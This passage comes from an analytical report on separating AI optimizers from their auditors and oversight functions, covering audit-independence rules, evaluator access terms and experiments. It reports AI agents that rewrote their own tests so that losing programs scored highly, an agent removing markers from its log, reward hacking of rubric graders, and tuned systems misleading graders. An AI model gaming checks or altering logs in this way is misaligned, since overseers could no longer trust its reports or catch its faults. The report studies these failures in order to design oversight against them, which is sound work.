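A plant's safety system can usually compare a pressure with a fixed limit, but no such limit divides an AI deployment's fair replies from its unfair ones. Calculations based on random failures may also understate the danger of sharing components with an optimizer, because an optimizer keeps whatever gets past the check, while a sensor's failures don't depend on what the safety system can detect. But most of the insurer's mistakes are far less serious than an explosion, and the NRC's approach to small reactors suggests that low-risk deployments need less separation.

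### A test vehicle that delayed its own braking

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

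Uber had been concerned that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause in which the software could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if it could no longer prevent a collision. The vehicle was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

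By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the vehicle would have hit her at about 17 mph if it had braked at the software's maximum force as soon as it recognized the emergency. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With that limit, the same calculation puts the impact speed at more than 30 mph, even with braking from the same moment.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the impact to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

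Uber disabled Volvo's braking to avoid conflicts with its own system, not to make the ride smoother. The two companies told investigators that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and decided which system should have priority, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. An independent safety system can therefore need extra engineering before it is usable.

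The human operator was the main protection during the pause, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down toward it for 34% of the time that the vehicle was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the vehicles. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

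The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a maneuver can be reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms. The suppression became more dangerous because it depended on other protections that Uber had also weakened. The insurer could make the same mistake by loosening its monitor because staff review the conversations, and later cutting the reviews because it has a monitor.

Before Uber resumed testing, it removed the pause and made its safety teams independent of the teams developing the software. It then reported no increase in false alarms, though its cars now drove at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. The pause may have prevented fewer false alarms than Uber expected, at least at low speeds.

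Separate teams might not have prevented the crash, because the software's failure to track the woman was a more basic fault than the pause. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software recognized her as a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, avoiding the crash. The case is also only indirect evidence about automated optimizers, because engineers chose all of these settings themselves.

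### A fair comparison

None of this evidence compares combined and separate AI tools under equal conditions. Joshi and Shukla changed several things at once, and Wahi did not run a combined loop for comparison. The documentation from LangChain, Braintrust and AWS describes what their products do but does not show whether separate tools would do it better.

Researchers could make the comparison with a simulated claims assistant. They would vary whether the optimizer can edit the tests and thresholds, whether it sees the audit's detailed findings or only a summary, and whether the auditor runs on the optimizer's model or a different one. Testing every combination would take eight arrangements, from fully combined to fully separate, and would show which kind of sharing is harmful. Every arrangement would start with the same prompt and get the same computing and staff time. Otherwise, a separate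 auditor might do better only because more work went into that arrangement.

In each run, the researchers would plant a fault, such as an instruction that leads the assistant not to mention the customer's right to appeal. They would also look for new faults the optimizer introduced. Reviewers would read a random sample of the conversations, including those the audit had passed, without knowing which arrangement they were judging. The main result would be the total harm to simulated customers, not the number of faults each audit reported. The researchers would also compare repair times, false alarms and the quality of the assistant's ordinary work.

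The researchers would need about 80 planted faults on each side of a comparison to distinguish an audit that finds 80% of them from one that finds 60%, by the usual statistical standards. Each comparison would split the runs in half, so 160 runs with one planted fault each, or 20 per arrangement, would be enough to test each kind of sharing. They would need several times as many runs to learn whether one kind does more damage when another is also present.

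Each run would also have to be long enough for the optimizer to come across weaknesses in the audit. A short trial would favor the combined tool, because faster repairs help immediately, while any loss of detection may take many rounds to develop.

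## What independence do laws, standards and evaluators require?

Nobody has run that comparison, so regulators and standards bodies have had to set their independence requirements without it. Most of their rules are about people who check other people's work, and few address auditors that are programs.

### Rules for checking inside an organization

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls. Federal agencies have to use it, and many private companies choose to. Its control on separation of duties requires an organization to identify which duties should be split between different people and to set access permissions to match. NIST gives the example that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

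Another control in the catalog requires organizations to protect audit records, and the tools that write them, from unauthorized changes and deletion. If a system's failure would do severe damage, the organization must also keep the audit records on a physically separate system and protect them with cryptography. An optional addition requires two people to approve any deletion.

NIST also requires independent assessors for all but the lowest-risk federal systems. They must have no real or apparent conflict of interest over how the system is built or run, and they may not assess their own work. They can, however, come from another part of the same organization. If an organization is too small for that, NIST accepts an assessment by the system's own staff, provided independent experts carefully review the results. A small company that can only afford a combined tool could similarly pay an outsider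 to spend a few days a year reviewing the tool's findings.

The catalog's rule on least privilege covers users and software acting for them, so it could limit an optimizer's write access, but its rule on separation of duties refers to individuals. An organization could comply with all of these controls while running its optimizer and its auditor on one model under two accounts.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. A compliance officer at the insurer would qualify, regardless of which model the officer's audit program used.

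US bank regulators used to define independence more fully. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, said that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. It called for "effective challenge", which it said depended on incentives, competence and influence. OpenAI's expert testers were competent enough to notice that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but didn't have enough influence to stop it.

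In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, states that the new guidance is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), independent challenge is still one of the guidance's main themes.

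The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used a language model to validate its credit-scoring model would have guidance for the credit-scoring model but none for the language model. The OCC says the agencies will soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, so they may fill this gap.

### When the EU requires an outside body

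The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The law lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and credit. For nearly all of them, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, then declares that the system complies. The insurer's claims assistant for flooded kitchens is probably not on the list. A system that priced health insurance would be, but its provider could still assess it without an outside assessor.

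Providers must involve an outside body, called a notified body, in two main situations. One is biometric identification and similar systems, if the provider has not fully followed the official technical standards or none exist. The other is AI in products such as medical devices, where existing product law already requires an outside check.

The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or do consulting that conflicts with their independent judgment. The body can examine the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body.

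The Act requires a new assessment for a substantial modification. However, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider might argue that an optimizer's weekly prompt rewrites fall under this exception. If they do, one assessment could cover years of optimization.

The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint experts who are independent of all AI providers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, describes draft rules that would give these evaluators access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters) and hosting infrastructure, as well as any access that the provider's own employees have. This is the EU's strongest form of independence, because the provider neither chooses the evaluators nor controls their access.

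### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that comparable laws in California and New York do not require them. The first audits are due from January 2028, or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough to be covered, whichever is later.

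Illinois's SB 315 defines an auditor's independence mainly in financial terms. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it was signed, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in common except the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also be competent, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says includes technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

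The rule on fees would stop a developer from promising an auditor a bonus for a clean report. But the developer hires the auditor every year, so the auditor could still hope each year for the next contract. Auditors in Gujarat were under the same pressure.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes in redacted form. The auditor must then report whether the developer complied and, according to DLA Piper (2026), include recommendations.

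The audit standard is less reassuring, because the developer sets much of it. The audit covers the part of the law that requires each developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak one.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own conditions

On September 29, 2026, several large AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter definitions. But the accord does leave these points open, so two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality.

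Developers have begun to define evaluator independence themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces that METR will get access similar to an employee's.

Evaluators have also set a standard for their own independence. AEF-1, from a group of twelve research organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish a policy for handling them. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as someone on the evaluation also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

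The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further for evaluators who work inside a company. They should have no other significant business with AI developers, and their pay should not depend on their findings. The company should give them the access of a senior employee and a direct line to its board, and it should not be able to retaliate against them. Their funding should continue even if they write an unflattering report. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

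Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how a member of this community applies AEF-1. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, holds no equity in AI developers and accepts no funding that would give a donor editorial control. Nobody who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it may evaluate its systems. Transluce may charge developers for evaluations if it discloses that it does, but it had not charged any by November 2026.

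The policy also discloses that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions, and nothing from the companies themselves. No single employee controls Transluce, and few evaluators publish figures like these. But without the goodwill of Anthropic's employees, Transluce could lose almost a third of its income.

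The 38% may also understate the connection, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the donor worked there at the time of the gift. A donation from someone who left Anthropic last year with valuable shares would not appear in either figure.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has studied the funding of these groups, thinks they only appear independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' backers paid for the groups that inspect oil companies. The essay's test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict of interest would trust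 the assessment materially less.

The essay documents connections but does not identify any finding that they changed. Its case is therefore weaker than the one against Gujarat's auditors, whose readings the researchers could compare with independent ones. A donor who gives money without conditions also has less direct influence than a factory that chooses its own inspector. Still, an evaluator is useful mainly because people trust it, and the test in METR's policy is about trust.

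People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the only reply that Bak-Coleman records. A second essay followed in December, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists gaps in the standard:

- The checklist asks about current employment by a developer, but not about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
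- It covers shares that a spouse or dependent holds, but not, for example, a sister's.
- A developer's competitor may control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses any equity stake.
- An evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- Nothing in it can stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, may be an example of an assessor with ties to a provider's competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But the EU would require a notified body to be independent of the provider's competitors, while AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still has one.

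The gap over job offers has also come up in practice. One member of a METR team assessing Anthropic had been in talks about a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR could correctly answer "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks anyway and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR did more than the checklist required, which supports Bak-Coleman's view that the checklist requires too little.

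This gap could easily be closed by adding a line to a form asking evaluators to disclose any recent work for a developer. Barring everyone who had done such work would exclude many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained. The worry about being invited back is much harder to fix, because it arises whenever a developer can decide which evaluators to let in.

### What Anthropic could change in METR's reports

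METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much the terms of access can vary, even between the same two organizations. In September, METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The work was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced the wider access, and they expected different terms in future.

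METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

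METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them rested on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know the report was censored, but they still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. The Forum's letter might not have prevented the redactions, because it allows companies to protect intellectual property, which arguably includes research methods that would help a competitor.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot solve this problem.

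### Changing who pays

Some lawmakers want governments to license independent verification organizations, which would compete to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five such organizations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

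The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also loses money if the assessment is wrong. If an insurer charged a developer for a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion payout and the true chance were 3%, the insurer would lose $20 million a year on average, while a certifier who made the same mistake would keep the fee.

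This resembles making an optimizer pay for the harm it causes, and it has similar limits. If the policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident does $20 billion of damage, the insurer pays for only 5% of the damage. Feedback is also slow because accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is 3% a year, the lenient insurer has a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its low prices would attract customers during that time.

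The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies instead of letting developers choose, and fund the system through industry fees. This is close to the arrangement that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, except that companies could decide whether to join, and they would have less reason to join the more they had to hide.

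Better incentives do not guarantee a useful audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that belongs to the Forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of automated hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that even well-intentioned assessors find it very hard to build tests that measure what they want to measure.

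### One test for all of them

The table compares the main texts on a practical version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales.

| Text | Who pays the auditor? | Who can alter its evidence? | Which model does it run on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Bars conflicts of interest, but allows in-house assessors | Requires protection of logs | No rule |
| NIST AI framework | Allows in-house experts | No specific rule | No rule |
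| US bank guidance, 2026 | Recommends independent challenge | Recommends documentation | Excludes generative AI |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | The provider assesses itself | The provider holds the evidence | No rule |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The provider pays a body with no other ties to it | The body may run its own tests | No rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer pays a fee that cannot depend on the result | The auditor sees unredacted material | No known rule |
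| AEF-1 and the Forum's letter | Bar control by the developer and pay that depends on findings | The letter would limit redactions | No known rule |

Most of these texts address payment in some way, but none takes the choice of auditor away from the company, except in the EU when the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model. They do less to protect the evidence that auditors rely on. An auditor in Illinois could read a complete, unredacted log that an engineer had rewritten the week before. Only SP 800-53 directly requires protection against such changes, and it was written for computer security in general.

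The last column is nearly empty, even though language models now do much of the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the EU, does address automated tests, which language models often grade. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance on these tests but is not binding.

Disclosure rules come closest to covering which model an auditor uses. Transluce promises to report gifts such as computing credits in any research that uses them, which would often reveal whose model it had used. In November, METR disclosed that Anthropic, the company it was assessing, had not paid it but had supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If those tokens were for Claude, as seems likely, Anthropic's own model helped process the evidence about Anthropic. METR's staff conducted the interviews and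 reached the conclusions themselves, so the risk was probably small. But an evaluator could use the developer's model for far more of its work and still count as independent under every text in the table.

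## Which oversight functions need to be separate, and how separate?

The eight oversight functions in an AI deployment need different degrees of separation from the optimizer, but most laws and standards treat an auditor as a single party that either is or is not independent. For example, the insurer's optimizer can learn a lot from reading old conversations with little risk, but if it can also edit them, it can hide almost any failure.

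### Four questions about each function

For each function, the insurer can ask whether the optimizer can change it, whether the optimizer uses its results to choose between versions of the assistant, whether it would fail when the assistant does, and who can overrule it. The table gives the answers for an insurer that has bought a combined tool and taken no further precautions.

| Function | Can the optimizer change it? | Does the optimizer select on its result? | Would it fail together with the assistant? | Who can overrule it? | Separation needed |
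|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Yes, if the tool drafts the criteria | Yes, through the grading | Yes, if the tool drafts it from the assistant's instructions | Senior management | Strict |
| Holding test cases and labels | Yes, from the same account | Yes | Yes, if the assistant's model wrote the answers | Whoever administers the account | Strict for a sealed set, shared for the rest |
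| Grading | Yes, by editing the grader's instructions | Yes, in every round | Yes, if both use one model | Claims staff who reread the replies | Split |
| Monitoring in use | Yes, for instance by sending replies around it | Yes, if flags lower the score | Yes, if both use one model | Staff who review the flags | Split |
| Setting thresholds | Yes | Yes, if reviews cost money | Rarely | Whoever sets the budget | Strict |
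| Keeping logs | Yes, from the same account | Seldom | Yes, if the assistant writes its own record | Whoever administers the account | Strict for changes, shared for reading |
| Approving releases | Yes, with automatic acceptance | Yes | Yes, if the approver sees only the optimizer's scores | Senior management | Strict |
| Investigating incidents | Partly, by choosing what to examine | Yes, when it tests a repair | Yes, if the same model diagnoses the fault | The managers responsible for the fault | Shared for diagnosis, strict for the final report |

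Strict separation means someone outside the optimization team controls the function and the optimizer cannot change it. A split function has two versions, one for the optimizer to learn from and one that the auditor keeps. For a shared function, the optimizer and the auditor can use the same tool.

Anyone who controls the logs, the sealed test cases, the thresholds or the release decision can hide a failure alone. Someone who can edit the logs can delete the conversation in which the assistant discouraged a customer from making a claim. A lax threshold can keep harmful replies from reaching the staff who would recognize them, and an approver can release a prompt that failed every test. Access to the test cases can be just as damaging. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt optimizer reached 95.3% accuracy when it could learn from the test examples and 73.4% when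 it could not. An insurer could not expect the extra 22 points to carry over to new customers.

The standard belongs in the same group, because an optimizer that drafts the rule on fair treatment can redefine a failure as acceptable behavior. Keeping the standard separate takes little effort, since the insurer seldom changes it. The optimizer must also be unable to change the permission list, as Clark and Wilson's rule E4 requires, or it could give itself any of the other powers.

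The failures developers have already reported are a fair test of these ratings. Strict control of test cases, logs and release approval would have addressed three of them: the copied answers in Wahi's tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of markers from its log, and the relaxed safety instructions that self-improving agents accepted.

Someone has to check that the measurements are right even when the oversight functions are separate. In Wahi's loops, separation alone would not have preserved the tax rules or stopped the empty prompt, because a new owner would have inherited the same wrong label and default ratings.

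### When an agent writes its own tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared combining optimization and auditing with separating them, though in video games rather than with customers. Language models wrote programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model rewrote both its program and the tests it used to judge the program. In Pong, six of the seven models ended with a program that lost every point, while their own tests gave those programs scores of 83% to 100%.

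The researchers then tried several safeguards on six of the models in another game, Breakout, where a human player scores about 30. The averages across the six models were:

| Arrangement | Average final score |
|---|---|
| The model's own tests, with no protection | 9.1 |
| The model's own tests, which it may only make stricter | 7.3 |
| A hidden outside audit that answers only "accept" or "reject" | 21.5 |
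| The same audit, with its scores revealed to the model | 15.4 |

The hidden audit also restored the old program whenever it rejected a new one, but this does not seem to explain the improvement by itself. When the models' own tests decided whether to restore the old program, the five models that finished in time averaged only 9.6, while the same five averaged 21.6 with the hidden audit.

Guo and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and the results varied widely. Most of the apparent benefit of hiding the scores came from one model. Excluding that model, the averages were 18.8 with hidden scores and 15.9 with revealed ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using an outside test than for keeping its scores secret.

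A short piece of theory explains why writing more careful tests may not be enough. Suppose a rule uses only evidence that the agent can see, wrongly rejects a share α of good versions and wrongly accepts a share β of bad ones. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the visible evidence looks for good and bad versions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (never confusable). The insurer's log looks much the same whether customers got help or gave up, so TV might be only 0.2. Any rule that wrongly rejects just 10% of good prompts must then accept at least 70% of bad ones. The same limit applies to a separate auditor who reads only that log and telephones no customers.

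### One grader for tuning and another for the audit

An optimizer with no feedback from a grader cannot improve anything, so the insurer cannot simply lock all grading away. It can use two graders:

1. The optimizer works with a tuning grader and a set of tuning cases, and may read every score and explanation.
2. When a draft is ready, the release program has an audit grader score the draft and the live prompt on sealed cases.
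3. The release program tells the optimizer only whether it accepts the draft.
4. The compliance department reads the detailed results. If a fault needs repair, it gives the optimizer a few of the sealed cases that show the fault. Those become tuning cases, and claims specialists write replacements.

An optimizer seems to lose little performance when it gets only a one-word answer about each attempt. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), AI agents developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

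*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for deciding which changes to accept. A language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types, and the researchers reused the same 2,000 test cases for 200 rounds. In 30 runs, a rule that always kept the best-scoring change accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no real improvement. A stricter rule that revealed only whether it accepted each change accepted about 96, all of them real improvements. Both rules raised true accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The false improvements did little lasting damage to the forest program, but at the insurer each one would put a new prompt into 100,000 conversations a month.

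The agents in these experiments had plenty of other data to learn from, including 20,000 development examples in Sun and colleagues' case. An optimizer that received only one-word answers and had no tuning cases would probably do much worse.

The audit grader also has to differ from the tuning grader in the right ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers. One grader gave the rewards, and three strong models from different vendors checked its work. With a weak, cheap grader, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical checklist items early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger, more expensive grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. So the insurer should not spend less on the tuning grader just because it has a separate audit.

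Using different vendors did not help when the checklist was incomplete. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The insurer's compliance department should therefore write its own criteria for the audit grader, and the people who read the random sample should sometimes work without a checklist.

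Neither the tuning grader nor the audit grader should learn from the other. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when the tuning grader had learned from the audit grader, the tuned system could mislead both. It could also mislead GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training but came from the same vendor as the audit grader.

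Graders also need their own sealed cases. Wahi tuned a code grader until it matched the reference ratings on 80% of 15 directories, but it matched them on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The rule for accepting drafts can also let small losses accumulate. Guo and colleagues' audit allowed a small drop in score so that chance variation would not block every change, but it compared each new version with the one it would replace. If the insurer allowed a drop of one percentage point per release, ten releases could take the share of fair replies from 90% to 80% without a rejection. The insurer should also set a fixed minimum that every draft has to meet.

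### How a sealed test wears out

Even a one-word answer reveals something about the sealed cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explained how this adds up. After k yes-or-no answers, there are 2ᵏ possible histories, and each could lead the optimizer to a different next draft. If the test has a chance β of being badly wrong about any one draft, the chance that it is wrong about the draft the optimizer actually submits could be as high as

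2ᵏβ.

If β is one in a million, that limit is about 0.1% after ten answers. After 20 answers it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Full scores reveal more than these answers do. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the statistical guarantee can vanish once someone has consulted a test about as many times as it has cases.

These are worst cases, and the harm is often smaller in practice. Bertran and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers have reused public tests for years with surprisingly little harm, perhaps because successful methods tend to be simple. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of the automatic searches for good model settings it examined. But when Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the test data and told them to maximize the score by any means,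 the test score was more than 10% too good at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Small tests can mislead. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 cases and then differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 new ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also chose a prompt using 24 tasks, and the improvement shrank on 500 others. In 115 of the 162 optimization runs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a larger comparison, the final test score was lower than the best score the optimizer found during its search. Differences between the two sets of cases may explain some of that gap.

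Sun and colleagues' method gives an idea of how many cases reuse requires. Suppose the insurer submits one draft a week and wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a false improvement. In week t, after p earlier acceptances, it may allow this draft an error rate of only

δ = 0.05 / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)],

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways in which the earlier acceptances could have fallen among the earlier weeks. If the draft and the live prompt get different results on a share d of cases, the number of cases needed to detect an improvement of Δ is roughly

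n = 2d ln(2/δ) / Δ².

With d at 10% and Δ at 5 percentage points, the insurer needs about 400 cases for its first draft. By week 50, after five acceptances, it needs about 2,400. If a claims specialist takes 15 minutes to prepare a case, that is 100 hours of work for the first draft and 600 hours for a set that lasts the year. Writing a fresh set of 400 every week would take far more time, so a large sealed set is better for a company that releases often. A company that releases twice a year could write new cases each time.

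### Monitoring and diagnosis

The insurer can split monitoring similarly. The optimizer should receive examples of replies that staff have confirmed as harmful, instead of a score that falls with every flag. Some of these examples should come from the random sample, since the optimizer would otherwise learn to avoid only the kinds of harm the monitor detects. If the insurer can afford a second monitor, its flags should go only to the staff who review them.

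The case for sharing is strongest for diagnosis, where a combined tool's complete records are most useful. The auditor can read the same records as the optimizer, provided neither can change them. Work that the auditor has rejected for cheating is one exception to sharing, because agents that can read such work sometimes copy it.

An incident report also has to explain why the checks missed the fault, and the optimization team may be responsible for some of those checks, so someone else should write that part. An investigator doesn't necessarily need to know how the grader works. In *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted hidden biases in eight graders, and models learned to exploit six of them. An auditing agent that knew nothing about the graders still flagged all of those six training runs.

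### A small insurer with one engineer

Suppose the insurer is small, with 5,000 conversations a month, one engineer and one combined platform. The engineer cannot be independent of the optimizer, so the owner and the head of claims have to hold the powers that need strict separation.

The platform copies every conversation, prompt version and threshold change to the owner's storage account. The engineer can read the copies but not alter them. The head of claims keeps 120 sealed cases, and a second vendor's model grades each new prompt on them. A fault that affects 5% of replies will almost certainly appear among them, and one that affects 1% has about a 70% chance of appearing. The engineer will probably have to build the release program, so an outside contractor should check it once, and only the owner should have the password to change it.

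The engineer may go back to an earlier approved prompt or tighten the monitor at any time, but needs the owner's consent to release a new prompt or loosen the monitor. The owner doesn't have to understand the prompt, only to confirm that the sealed test passed and that this month's sample is not overdue.

That sample consists of randomly chosen conversations, which a claims handler who does not answer to the engineer reads in full. If the reader finds no harmful conversations among n, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. At four minutes per conversation, the effort looks like this:

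| Conversations read each month | Time | Rate the insurer can rule out if none is harmful | Chance of finding at least one if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 hours | 5% | 45% |
| 150 | 10 hours | 2% | 78% |
| 300 | 20 hours | 1% | 95% |

Reading 150 conversations a month seems a reasonable choice. If a fault affects one conversation in 500, this gives a 26% chance of catching it in any month and a 97% chance over a year. Replacing ten sealed cases a month takes another two and a half hours, and approving four releases takes about an hour. The whole arrangement takes less than two working days a month, plus about 30 hours at the start to write the sealed cases. The second vendor's fees are extra.

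On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, this arrangement gets a 1 for control, because everyone works for the owner, and a 1 for evidence, because the platform's provider could still alter the logs. Its overall grade is therefore 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 1 on every scale for low-risk systems and 2 for high-risk ones, so the arrangement would meet the minimum for a claims assistant but not for a system that decides who gets health insurance.

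An owner who can afford only one improvement should probably choose logs that an outside witness can verify. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, when an audit scores 1 on every scale, better evidence raises its chance of catching its most difficult fault by 17 percentage points, while improving the auditor's control or components alone doesn't raise it at all. This result follows from their assumption that two of the four faults leave no trace in ordinary logs, but an owner who suspects that someone might rewrite the records should make the same choice.

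### A large developer with separate teams

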